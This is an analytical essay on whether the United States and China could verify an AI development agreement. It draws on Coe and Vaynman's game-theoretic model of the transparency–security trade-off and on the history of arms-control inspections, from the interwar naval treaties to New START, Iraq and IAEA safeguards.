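Tan's reasoning depends on the doubtful assumption that the loser would get almost nothing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say it is not obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and that fear of a rival gaining one is as good a reason to cooperate as to race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would free anyone from the threat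 of nuclear retaliation. An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off any network.

If Fearon is right, the prize is smaller and the case for racing is weaker, but the danger may also be smaller. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden progress that would make a lead decisive would also make AI hardest to control. Slower progress would shrink both sides of the RAND inequality, and it is unclear which would shrink more.

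### What if leaders are wrong about the payoffs?

Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. A government that expects a rival's lead to be decisive may race, or even attack, although Fearon's reasoning shows it has little to fear. Leaders' public statements don't reveal much about which game they think they are in. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Yet both countries' presidents have also spoken in favour of safeguards.

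Mueller is right about what drives governments, but beliefs can change with evidence, and different kinds of monitoring data affect different beliefs. Chip counts and computing logs help a government judge whether its rival is holding back, but not how dangerous AI is. Incident reports and test results might help with the second question. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese laboratory had briefly lost control of an AI system, the Americans would learn something about the risks in their own laboratories. A channel for reporting incidents could therefore make restraint more attractive, even though it wouldn't itself limit what either state does.

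### Warning as a smaller bargain

A leader gives up more under a cap than a laggard does. The leader loses the chance to extend its lead, while the laggard gains time to catch up, unless the cap holds the laggard in second place. Daley's agreement to declare large training runs avoids this problem because both sides keep building. The American and Chinese governments' incident channel and dialogue are similarly modest. Erica Lonergan, in War on the Rocks, describes them as confidence-building measures, which reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

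Reliable warning of a rival's actions is valuable because it spares a state unnecessary emergency responses. Suppose a state sees a 30% chance each year that its rival will start a training run big enough to require an emergency response, and each response uses 10 units of resources. Without warning, a nervous state may respond every year to be safe. With reliable warning, it responds only when it must, using an average of 3 units a year, so the agreement saves it 7. In return, it gives up its own chance to surprise the rival. It should sign if it values that chance at less than 7 units a year.

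Daley's conditions for such a bargain are similar in form. Both sides must expect development to continue and must not expect a small, temporary lead to bring lasting dominance, and the burden of emergency mobilisation must outweigh the benefit of concealment. A leading state that expects lasting dominance will refuse. The trailing state gives up less ability to surprise its rival and can learn more, so it is likely to welcome the agreement, even though its declarations will show how far behind it is.

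A narrow lead is therefore more favourable to monitoring than a wide one. McGuire's point that China believes it can catch up is a good objection to a cap, because a cap would require China to stop just short of its goal. But a close race may help a warning agreement, because a leader that could soon be overtaken has its own reasons to want notice.

### When states show their strength and when they hide it

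Even without an agreement, states sometimes want their rivals to know what they can do, because a capability can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Yet protecting an AI project from attack may require both publicity and secrecy. Mueller's list of ways to avert such attacks includes strengthening facilities, concealing them, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival through openness. A government might therefore advertise that its data centres could survive a strike but hide where they are, while inspectors would learn both.

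Unlike deterrence, reassurance requires a state to convince its rival that it can't or won't do something. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and so give them less reason to attack first. Promises provide little reassurance because a government that makes them while other powers constrain it might behave differently if AI freed it from those constraints. Its officials may also change their minds or be replaced. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, since a modest increase in their confidence in US restraint might be enough to prevent an attack.

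Openness reassures a rival most when the rival has little to fear. A state can calm its rival by proving that its AI is far from giving it a decisive advantage, but proof that it is close may provoke the attack it hoped to avoid. A state that is close therefore has good reason to hide its progress, as does one that plans a surprise. A weak state may also hide its AI, because its rival might overestimate the state's strength and treat it with more caution.

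Secrecy also carries risks. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has, because each may misjudge the other. She thinks a faster, more transparent race could even be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, since competitors in a hurry neglect safety. An agreement to give warning could address part of Kreps's concern without requiring anyone to speed up.

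Governments don't fully control what they reveal, because a company's product launch can alarm a foreign army even if the company's government had no part in it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest cite.

Monitoring takes away some of a government's control over what its rivals learn about its AI. A state can now announce an impressive model when it suits it and stay silent about a failed one. Under an agreement, it would have to declare both, on a fixed schedule, to a rival that could check what it declared. A government that enjoys showing off its AI may therefore still refuse to let anyone inspect it.

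## Why might a state that keeps the rules still refuse inspectors?

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the usual explanation for the failure of arms control, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, doesn't fully explain it. A state can give a rival's inspectors so much access that they would detect any cheating at once. Both sides would then save the cost of an arms race, which could be large. In 2016 the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, about 2.2% of everything it produced. Yet states seldom strike such bargains, even when they have no plan to cheat.

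Coe and Vaynman attribute such refusals to the transparency–security trade-off, which affects honest states as much as cheats. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for forbidden weapons will also see which permitted weapons it holds and how an enemy might attack it. Harack and colleagues note that the trade-off is worst when the exposed information is sensitive and has little to do with the agreement. It disappears if a method can prove compliance without revealing anything else, or if the rival's spies already know whatever the inspectors would see.

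### The order of moves

The model has two states. State A monitors, and state B may arm, which means acquiring a capability that would help it in a conflict. For an AI agreement, that could be a secretly trained model. The two states are dividing something they both want, worth 1 in each period, and the game has no fixed end. Each period goes as follows:

1. A either takes costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share.
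2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed.
3. B accepts the offer or rejects it. Rejection ends the game in conflict.
4. If B has accepted, it decides out of A's sight whether to try to arm.
5. If the attempt succeeds, both states know immediately, and B bargains from a stronger position from then on. If it fails, A may or may not detect that B tried.

A's costly action could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or a military build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these as conflict because each costs a lot and is meant to preserve A's power relative to B's. In an AI race, conflict could mean sabotage or a rush to build a stronger system first.

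The model is easier to follow with invented numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | Weight of the next period relative to the present one | 0.9 |
| *λ* | Chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.3 |
| *k* | Cost of one attempt | 0.1 |
| *τ* | Chance that A detects an attempt that has failed | 0.2 if B is closed, more if B is open |
| *C* | Value of conflict to each state while B is unarmed and closed | 4 |
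| *N* | Value of conflict to B once it is armed | 9 |

A prize of 1 per period, with a discount factor of 0.9, is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Conflict leaves the two states with 8 between them, so it destroys 2.

Without a deal, B will try to arm, because the expected gain from an attempt, 0.9 × 0.3 × (9 − 4) = 1.35, exceeds the 0.1 it uses up. If B tries in every period until it succeeds, it can expect about 6.30 even if A gives it nothing in the meantime. A can get 4 by fighting now, so keeping the peace would take 10.30, but B's attempts leave only about 9.73 for the two to share. A therefore fights immediately, and each state gets 4.

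B stays closed to monitoring throughout, although A already knows that B means to arm. B refuses because opening up would only weaken it in a conflict, and A would take advantage by offering it less or by attacking. Coe and Vaynman stress in their online appendix that the refusal has nothing to do with hiding the weapons programme.

### A deal that relies on spies and satellites

In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A rewards it with a larger share than it could otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, the reward stops and the two return to what they would have done without a deal, which here means conflict. B can stay closed to inspectors if A's own intelligence is good enough. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible only when:

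*δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ × (N − P) − k*

*S* is what the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and *P* is what B gets if A punishes it. The left side is the most that B can lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if B's attempt to arm succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and A detects it. The right side is B's temptation, the expected gain from arming minus its cost.

In the example, *S* is 2 and *P* is 4. The left side is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) × 2 = 0.79, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.25. The reward is too small to keep B honest, so there is no deal. For a deal to be possible, A's spies and satellites would have to detect 56% of failed attempts instead of 20%.

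Whether a deal can work without inspections depends on how well a state's own intelligence can detect cheating, relative to how tempting it is to cheat. Large warships are easier to limit this way than cyber weapons of similar military value, because a shipyard is hard to hide or to mistake for something civilian. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred. AI is closer to cyber weapons, because little of it shows up in satellite images.

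### Letting the inspectors in

If B admits inspectors, A detects more cheating but also becomes stronger in any conflict. Suppose that the payoff from conflict shifts from B to A in proportion to the added detection, at a rate of 0.8 for an increase from 0% to 100%. Raising detection from 20% to 80% then shifts 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so conflict is worth 4.48 to A and 3.52 to B, instead of 4 to each.

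A deal with inspections must meet two conditions. The first is the same inequality as before, with the higher detection rate and with *P* reduced to what B would get in a conflict while open. It stops B from arming behind the inspectors' backs. The second, where *O* is the value of conflict to A while B is open, is:

*1 + δO − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)*

In words, what A could get by attacking an exposed B, plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming, must not exceed the total value available. Otherwise no division of that value would keep both states in the deal. The 1 on the left is the value of the current period, which is included because B can break the deal only after accepting that period's offer.

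With a shift of 0.8, the first condition requires a detection rate of at least about 0.64, and the second allows at most about 0.96. Any level of monitoring between these limits can support a deal. To show why, the table lists the smallest share of the total of 10 that would keep each state from breaking the agreement.

| Shift in power per unit of added detection | Detection rate | A needs | B needs | Total | Is a deal possible? |
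|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.24 | 6.01 | 10.25 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.48 | 5.39 | 9.87 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.64 | 5.39 | 10.03 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.60 | 5.81 | 10.41 | No |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.20 | 5.39 | 10.59 | No |
| 2 | 1.0 | 5.60 | 5.39 | 10.99 | No |

At a detection rate of 0.5, B needs a large share because it has a good chance of cheating unnoticed. By 0.8, secret cheating is worth less to B than expelling the inspectors and arming openly, which is worth 5.39. Better inspections can't lower that figure, but they keep raising what A could gain from an attack. In the milder case, a deal that could hold if inspectors caught 80% of violations would therefore collapse if they caught all of them.

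If the shift is 2, the first condition requires a detection rate of at least 0.84 and the second allows no more than 0.51, so no level of monitoring satisfies both. With these numbers, no deal is possible if the shift exceeds about 1.24. Above that point, the two states could not find an arrangement that was safe for both by negotiating over which buildings to open and how much notice to give.

B may be willing to keep its promise in this situation, as long as A pays for it, but still refuse inspectors because A can't commit to not using what they learn. When an honest state refuses inspections, it does so because it doubts how the inspecting state will act later, and proving its own honesty won't remove that doubt.

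### Why temptation alone doesn't prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman's second corollary is that if monitoring reveals nothing that would help A in a conflict, some deal is always possible, however much B would gain by cheating. The inspections don't have to be perfect. In the example, with a shift of 0, a deal is possible at any detection rate above 0.56. If being armed were worth 9.9 to B, almost the whole prize, a rate of 0.76 would still be enough.

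With perfect monitoring, even a very large prize need not overwhelm an agreement, because B could pursue the same prize without one. A would learn of B's attempt immediately and respond as well, or as badly, as it would have without a deal. A deal therefore leaves neither state worse off militarily, and it spares both of them arming and conflict.

The argument depends on an assumption that Coe and Vaynman use in their proofs, that a period is so short that B has little chance of arming before A can react. The worked example gives B a 30% chance of success per period, which stretches this assumption, but the corollary still holds. At 50% it would fail, because B's temptation would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.15, while even certain detection would threaten it with a loss of only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With the other numbers unchanged, the corollary holds up to a chance of about 42%.

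For AI, a period is the time a government needs to notice a forbidden training run and respond to it. If that takes a week and the run takes four months, Coe and Vaynman's assumption is reasonable. It is much less reasonable if a government needs months to agree on a response, or if the violation is copying a finished model.

The time available may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep adding computing power. In the main example, a country that starts six months behind and secretly breaks the pause on the first day would need 12 months to overtake the leader. If it waited two years to break the pause, it would need less than six months because it would have far more chips, even though the official gap between the countries would be the same. A deal that was safe when both governments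 signed it could therefore become unsafe even if both complied.

### What makes inspections more or less revealing

Under the third corollary, when a state's own intelligence isn't good enough, a deal with inspections is possible only if the trade-off is mild enough to leave some level of monitoring that satisfies both conditions. The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants, where production is slow and hard to disguise. To check the second, they would have to search many military bases for small-scale work that could pass for ordinary explosives testing.

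The risk of accepting inspectors also depends on how open the state is. If a country has a free press and civilian companies run the relevant sites, much of its information is already public. Inspections threaten a closed state more, particularly if the army runs the sites and also protects the government from its own people. The more secretive of two rivals may therefore refuse the same terms that the other considers harmless.

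Katzke and Futerman think that controls on AI in general would probably fail, because civilians and soldiers use the same systems. They are more optimistic about a ban limited to superintelligence, since a state could keep its largest training clusters separate from the computers its armed forces rely on.

A third party could in principle remove the problem by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Daley's proposed joint secretariat would be only partly a third party, because officials of the rival government would help run it. Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party helps only if both states trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. Each state would also have to believe that the other's spies couldn't infiltrate it. In the example, a trusted inspectorate might reduce the shift from 2 to 0.8, but one that the rival's spies had infiltrated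 would leave it at 2.

### Which assumptions fail for AI?

In the model, A sometimes misses cheating but never wrongly suspects B. This assumption fits missiles better than AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for predicting harm. Harack and colleagues add that it is hard to tell reliably what kind of work chips are doing, even with good data on their use and nobody trying to hide it. An unusual but legal job could easily look like a forbidden one.

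Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would not change their results much, though frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain. The worked example, however, is rather sensitive to false alarms. If an innocent B sets off an alarm in one period out of twenty, and A always responds with conflict, the deal saves about 1.4 instead of 2, leaving the two states with 9.4 to share. They need more than 9.4 even in the milder case, so the deal collapses. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to investigate an alarm before anyone punishes the accused state, which usually means more access.

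The United States and China can both build advanced AI, so the assumption that only one side can arm also fails. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and both monitor. Deals are again possible if the trade-off is mild enough for both states, and impossible if it is too severe for either, but the states must now share the savings from the deal so that neither is tempted. Speed matters even more in this two-sided race. If both states had B's numbers from the example, even harmless and perfect monitoring would fail at a 30% chance of success per period, though it would work at 20%.

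The model assumes that monitoring costs nothing. Coe and Vaynman defend this by arguing that inspectors are cheap compared with armies, which is probably right for an agreement that averts a very expensive race. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives the expense more weight, noting that frequent inspections and permanently installed equipment cost far more than written reports. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected governments to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI was a lower priority for their security, but it added that this might change as the dangers became more urgent.

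In Gan's model, the financial cost of monitoring can prevent cooperation. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating, and the amount needed rises as the time to respond shrinks. With Gan's illustrative figures, cooperation is possible for almost 19 months. That rises to almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but cooperation never begins if monitoring costs twice as much. Evenly matched rivals need more monitoring because each could overtake the other quickly. Gan leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman study, and they leave out the financial cost. A real agreement would involve both, so each model is probably too optimistic about cooperation.

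In the model, A's chance of detecting cheating is also fixed once B has chosen to be open or closed. In practice, a cheater will look for gaps in the system. Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of detection equals that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false computing logs but only 30% of hidden data centres, the model's detection figure should be 0.3, which is too low for any of the deals in the table. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. B could then agree to adequate monitoring and secretly reduce it.

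Finally, both states in the model know what each would get from a conflict. Nobody knows this about AI, because its military value is still uncertain, as Harack and colleagues emphasise. If A overestimates what it would learn from inspections, B may refuse them for fear of an attack that would fail. The model also leaves out a weak state's wish to hide its weakness, because A already knows how strong B is.

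The basic trade-off remains under all of these changes, because none of them makes an inspector's knowledge less useful in a conflict. But the claim that temptation never prevents a deal may not hold, because it requires a fast response and reliable evidence, and an AI agreement might have neither.

### Is domestic politics the real obstacle?

Many earlier arms control scholars accepted that fear of spying sometimes hindered inspections, but considered domestic politics the more important barrier. Leaders have to satisfy legislators, generals and voters, any of whom may block a treaty that would benefit the country as a whole. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, describes American opponents of arms control who want to maximise national power without outside constraint. It says they have deliberately tried to erode the expertise and political support that arms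 control needs.

Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics is difficult largely because the trade-off between deterring cheating and limiting what inspections expose is severe. Hawks in one country demand inspections intrusive enough to deter cheating. The other country refuses them because they would expose too much, and the hawks then reject any weaker treaty. This dispute would not arise if inspections could deter cheating without exposing too much.

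The answer is convincing for hawks who worry about cheating, and it fits the history of the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded after redesigning the inspections to reveal less. It doesn't address opponents who reject limits on their own country even if the other side complies. They may demand impossible inspections because they expect the rival to refuse. From outside, a government that makes this demand in bad faith looks much like one that fears being cheated. Offering inspections that reveal less but detect cheating just as well could help tell them apart, because only a government that wants an agreement has a reason to accept.

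In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes arms control more likely on average, even when nobody can tell whether the new leaders are more trustworthy than the old ones. A state that is sure its rival would cheat sees no point in negotiating. If the rival then gets a new leader or faces unrest at home, the state becomes less sure, and the possible gains may justify the risk of an agreement, provided that it includes intrusive monitoring. But intrusive inspections also expose the most, and the rival's new government would have to accept them just when its hold on power may be least secure.

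## Which inspections have states accepted and refused in the past?

Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that rivals will limit their weapons without inspectors when their own intelligence can detect cheating. When it can't, they will admit inspectors if the visits would expose little else, and otherwise reach no agreement. Coe and Vaynman look for this pattern in Iraq, the years between the world wars and the Cold War. The table adds later treaties and the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

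| Case | What needed checking | What the host feared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties between the wars | Large warships | Little, since no inspectors came | Limits held until the mid-1930s |
| Land and air forces between the wars | Troops, aircraft, stocks | Showing how weak it was | No agreement |
| Test ban, 1963 | Underground nuclear explosions | Spying | A ban that left out underground tests |
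| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Spying | Limits that satellites could check |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Medium-range missiles | Exposure of permitted weapons | Inspections at agreed sites |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Exposure of warhead designs, disruption | Inspections until Russia halted them |
| Nuclear safeguards | Uranium and plutonium | Industrial espionage, loss of sovereignty | Wide acceptance, tighter rules after 1991 |
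| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Chemical plants and stockpiles | Exposure of unrelated secrets | Routine inspections, but no known challenge inspection |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Laboratories and factories | Loss of trade secrets | American rejection |
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Banned weapons programmes | Overthrow, endless sanctions | Obstruction, then expulsion of inspectors |

### Weapons that spies could count

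Large warships were the easiest weapons to limit between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties capped their number, size and guns without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report it long before it sailed. The British Admiralty thought inspectors "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. Spies couldn't detect a small excess in tonnage, but the navies didn't think it mattered.

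Armies and air forces were much harder to limit. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could probably have dealt with this, because they had worked in Germany, which had to accept close supervision after its defeat in 1918. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, since it had no other way to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain refused. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know.

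British ministers also worried about what France would learn. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors might have shown the French that Britain couldn't. This motive doesn't quite match Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state refuses inspectors because a rival could use what they learn in a conflict. The case is good evidence that honest states have secrets to protect, but weaker evidence for the model's mechanism. A government that had promised to protect its allies with its AI might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

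In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in SALT I to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. The Soviets rejected inspections for fear of espionage, according to Mauricio Baker's 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The two countries relied instead on satellites, which could count missile silos because silos don't move. Negotiations on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites.

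The balance of power could explain the difference equally well. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* links the start of serious arms control to the closing of that gap. Because the satellites and the balance of power both changed between 1964 and 1972, comparing those years can't show which mattered more.

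States may also do without inspections because they don't expect cheating. Before the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed warheads in 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that they couldn't confidently verify the cuts once an older treaty expired. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because a large arsenal was expensive to maintain.

### Three inspections or seven?

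In the early 1960s, seismographs couldn't always distinguish underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors every year. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were good enough.

The two governments then negotiated over the number of visits. In August 1960 the Soviets offered three a year after the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. They withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By then Moscow had also resumed testing, ending a voluntary pause of nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a new offer of two or three inspections. The US arms control agency's history, *Comprehensive Test Ban*,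 calls this offer a political concession.

The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year in February 1963. That April, a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. In July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three a year, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The American and British negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which required no inspectors.

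Invented numbers can illustrate what the two sides were arguing about. Suppose instruments record 70 unexplained tremors in a year, and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 42% chance. If better instruments reduce the unexplained tremors to 20, still including the five tests, three visits have a 60% chance. Better instruments could therefore improve detection more than four extra visits would, without giving inspectors more chances to spy.

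Neither government seems to have chosen its number this way. Daley writes in War on the Rocks that each figure was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. Officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many visits they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so compromising on five visits might not have produced an agreement.

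Underground nuclear testing continued for decades. A 1996 treaty would ban every nuclear explosion and allow on-site inspections, but it has never entered into force. States have still built a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which has operated for years and detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

### Inspections that reveal less

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based medium-range missiles, shows how much the design of an inspection can matter. These missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could easily miss them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth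 technology, radar and American manufacturing methods.

In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Americans knowingly accepted the remaining risk that the Soviets could hide some violations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a separate neutron detector that inspectors also used once the treaty was in force. It could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside but carried different warheads.

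The Soviet leadership changed its mind too, concluding that the generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, so visits would embarrass the army without weakening the country. The treaty probably needed both the new procedure and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985. New leadership is an obvious alternative to Coe and Vaynman's explanation, but a more trusting Soviet leader couldn't have solved the Americans' problem with their own proposal.

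Washington and Moscow extended inspections to long-range missiles in START I, signed in 1991. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, notes that they carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. START I's successor, New START, combined regular data exchanges with inspections of declared bases. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid the warheads' shape. New START's negotiators dropped the permanent monitors that START I had placed at missile factories, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

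These treaties also limited how much each side could inspect. Each set a yearly quota of between 10 and 28 inspections, and governments relied on satellites and spies to find secret sites. START I let a government suspend nearly all checks in a crisis so that it could scatter its nuclear forces to protect them. An AI agreement might need a similar exemption for military computing, although a government could use it to start a forbidden training run.

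New START's inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, President Vladimir Putin blamed Western support for Ukraine, according to Wasil and colleagues. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspections were no more revealing than before, but the war may have made any military information more dangerous to share, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would suggest. Putin may instead have used the treaty to retaliate. Either way, a crisis over Taiwan could end AI inspections, however well engineers had protected the secrets in the data centres.

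### Why did Iraq obstruct inspectors after disarming?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Arms Control Association explains that Iraq had to prove its compliance and that the Council tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. A special commission called UNSCOM inspected most of the weapons programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear one.

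Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed its remaining weapons in 1991, along with many of the records that could have proved it. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it hoped to revive them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept blocking inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Organization. That organisation had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, so inspectors who investigated it would learn how to reach him.

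Saddam Hussein's fear of inspections was reasonable, because the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people who were plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman argue that this fear explains why Iraq obstructed inspections, and that most American officials misread the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. That mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

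*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings that American forces captured. It concludes instead that Saddam and his advisers came to believe no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. Until 1995 they admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew, because they feared that any new confession would bring more punishment.

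In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew Iraq's weapons programmes well, fled to Jordan and began talking to the UN. Iraqi officials locked boxes of documents about the programmes in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and tipped off the inspectors. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to disclose the programmes while saving face. But the documents revealed a larger biological weapons effort than the UN had suspected, and Western analysts concluded at the time that Iraq was even better at deception than they had thought.

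In 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that Iraq's compliance on weapons should be enough to lift sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he stopped cooperating with inspections.

Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits the places where Iraq blocked inspectors, while Pauly's better fits the timing of its decision to stop cooperating. Pauly accepts that fear of overthrow became important in the late 1990s. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) adds in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Saddam had trouble controlling his own officials, so some of the obstruction may not have been his policy. Pauly's evidence casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's claim that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections that didn't endanger the regime, since even harmless inspections would have brought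 no relief from sanctions.

An AI agreement could face the same problem with its first declarations. A complete Chinese inventory might include chips imported in breach of American export controls. China would have little reason to list them unless it believed that the United States wouldn't punish it for doing so.

### International inspectors

Many states that would refuse a rival's inspectors have accepted inspectors from an international agency. The IAEA began in 1957 and at first inspected only research reactors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency took about 13 more years to produce its model agreement on inspections, which covers all the nuclear material a state declares. Governments worried about industrial espionage and falling behind commercially. The nuclear powers eased the commercial worry by volunteering their own civilian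 plants for inspection.

Under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, a state reports how much nuclear material it has at each site, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of enough to make a bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency has also protected its members' information well, and in 1998 it reported that it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards data. But international inspection bodies can't guarantee secrecy, since the CIA infiltrated UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs in the 1990s.

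Negotiators hadn't designed the safeguards to find undeclared sites, which left a serious gap. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, compared the arrangement to "a beat cop with a blindfold". The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would discover any secret plants, and thought states would never accept inspectors who could go almost anywhere. After the Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had nearly built a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited.

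In response, the agency began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. It also negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more sites at 24 hours' notice and ask to take samples anywhere in a country. Each state had to ratify the protocol separately, so it spread slowly, and many states still hadn't joined by 2023. Even with these powers, the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look.

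The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also gave inspectors only selective access. They could closely monitor reactors and enrichment plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think that Iran could not have safely accepted more, because visits to the bases would have helped the United States choose targets. The United States left the deal in 2018 because a new president considered it too weak, even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran complied.

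The Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed. Baker and colleagues, relying on a 2021 account, report that nobody has ever carried out one of the convention's challenge inspections. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, but it didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The other members responded with investigations and by suspending Syria's rights. Governments may avoid requesting challenge inspections because a failed accusation is embarrassing, or because a request would hint at how they learned of the site. Negotiators of an AI agreement shouldn't assume that states will use challenge inspections just because the text allows them.

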